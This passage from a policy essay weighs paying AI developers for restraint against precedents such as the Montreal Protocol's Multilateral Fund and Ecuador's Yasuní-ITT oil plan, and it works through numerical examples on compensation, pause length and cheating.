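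Paying for restraint also rewards developers for planning something worse. Suppose the developer announces a reckless project that would earn 95 and carry a 3% risk. It would rather build the fast system, which earns more, but outsiders can't be sure of that. If they believe the announcement, caution appears to spare them 60 and cost the developer only 5. Splitting the gain equally then raises the payment from 20 to 32.5. Outsiders could protect themselves by using a baseline from before the developer had a reason to exaggerate its plans.

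### What the world paid to protect the ozone layer

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer countries set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991 to help developing countries comply with the treaty. The fund pays for things such as new factory equipment and training for technicians and customs officers.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026. Developing countries phased out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys. The fund approved $4.49 billion, or about $8,800 a tonne. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals worldwide.

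The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental policy institute, attributes much of the treaty's success to the fund. That is plausible, but the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it and chemical companies' development of substitutes also contributed. The fund now also supports cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), cooling gases that warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all countries have met their first HFC targets, and developing countries' production and use began to fall in 2023. First-stage plans for 91 countries cost $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each.

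The ozone fund could be this cheap because it paid countries what it cost them to change, not what the ozone layer was worth to everyone. Likewise, in the AI example, being careful costs the developer 10, while compensation for the fast project costs 60. But a refrigerator with a safer gas still keeps food cold, whereas a developer that gives up superintelligence may have no substitute. The money would also have to go to different countries, because the ozone fund pays poorer countries to stop doing something dangerous, while most of the danger from AI comes from the United States and China.

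Compliance was also easier to check than it would be for limits on AI training, because scientists can measure the gases in the air but can't detect an undeclared training run that way. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat describes a continuing gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, that countries report and those that scientists observe.

Donors have also become less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that experts estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million in leftover money, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new amount adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of countries' needs. An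 AI agreement that relied on similar payments could weaken every three years.

### Why Ecuador drilled for its oil

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave more than 840 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, which was half the oil's market price according to PBS (2013). UBC's *Yasuní-ITT Project in Ecuador* describes a plan in which contributors would pay about $350 million a year for ten years and receive certificates for up to 407 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide, at about $9 a tonne.

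By August 2013 Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of what it had asked for. President Rafael Correa cancelled the plan and opened the area to drilling. Ten years later, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, without any such payment.

A treaty backed the Multilateral Fund, whose donors agreed on a total and divided the bill. No country was obliged to pay Ecuador to leave its oil in the ground, and every country would share the climate benefit whether or not it paid. One German minister promised €38 million, but the next ended the payments. Donors also had reason to worry that other oil producers would make the same demand, or that a later president would take the money and drill. A developer state that offered to stop a training run for a fee would probably meet the same doubts, because it could still build the system after the money was spent.

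### The case for paying for acceptance as well

Restraint rarely removes the whole risk. The careful project in the example still causes 30 in harm, and a deal that buys only restraint doesn't compensate outsiders for that harm. A charge for each point of risk would compensate them, but neither Chips for Peace nor the MIRI agreement is designed to do so.

Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would bring medical progress. On the earlier figures, halving child deaths worldwide would save about 150 million years of life annually, and a 1% extinction risk means an expected loss of 3.3 billion. Removing one percentage point of risk would therefore justify a pause of up to 22 years, counting only children among those AI would save and only people alive today among those extinction would kill. If AI also saved twice as many years of life among adults, the limit would be about seven years.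 A pause of several decades is justified on these figures only if it removes several percentage points of risk, as its supporters expect, or if AI would do much less for health.

Restraint may also fail. If the United States and China agreed to pause and one of them cheated, countries that had asked only for a pause would have neither safety nor money. They could reduce that danger by including the charge in the pause agreement, so that any developer resuming work would owe it before its first large training run.

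A group of countries with limited leverage should usually ask for safety before cash. In the earlier bargaining example, outsiders with some power to obstruct received a payment of 4. If each 1 a developer spends on precautions spares outsiders 3 in harm, as in this section's example, spending that 4 on precautions would spare them 12. But if one country held all the leverage and the 12 were split equally among 190 countries, its share would be about 0.06. Its government would gain far more by taking the 4 in cash, though the other 189 countries would be no safer.
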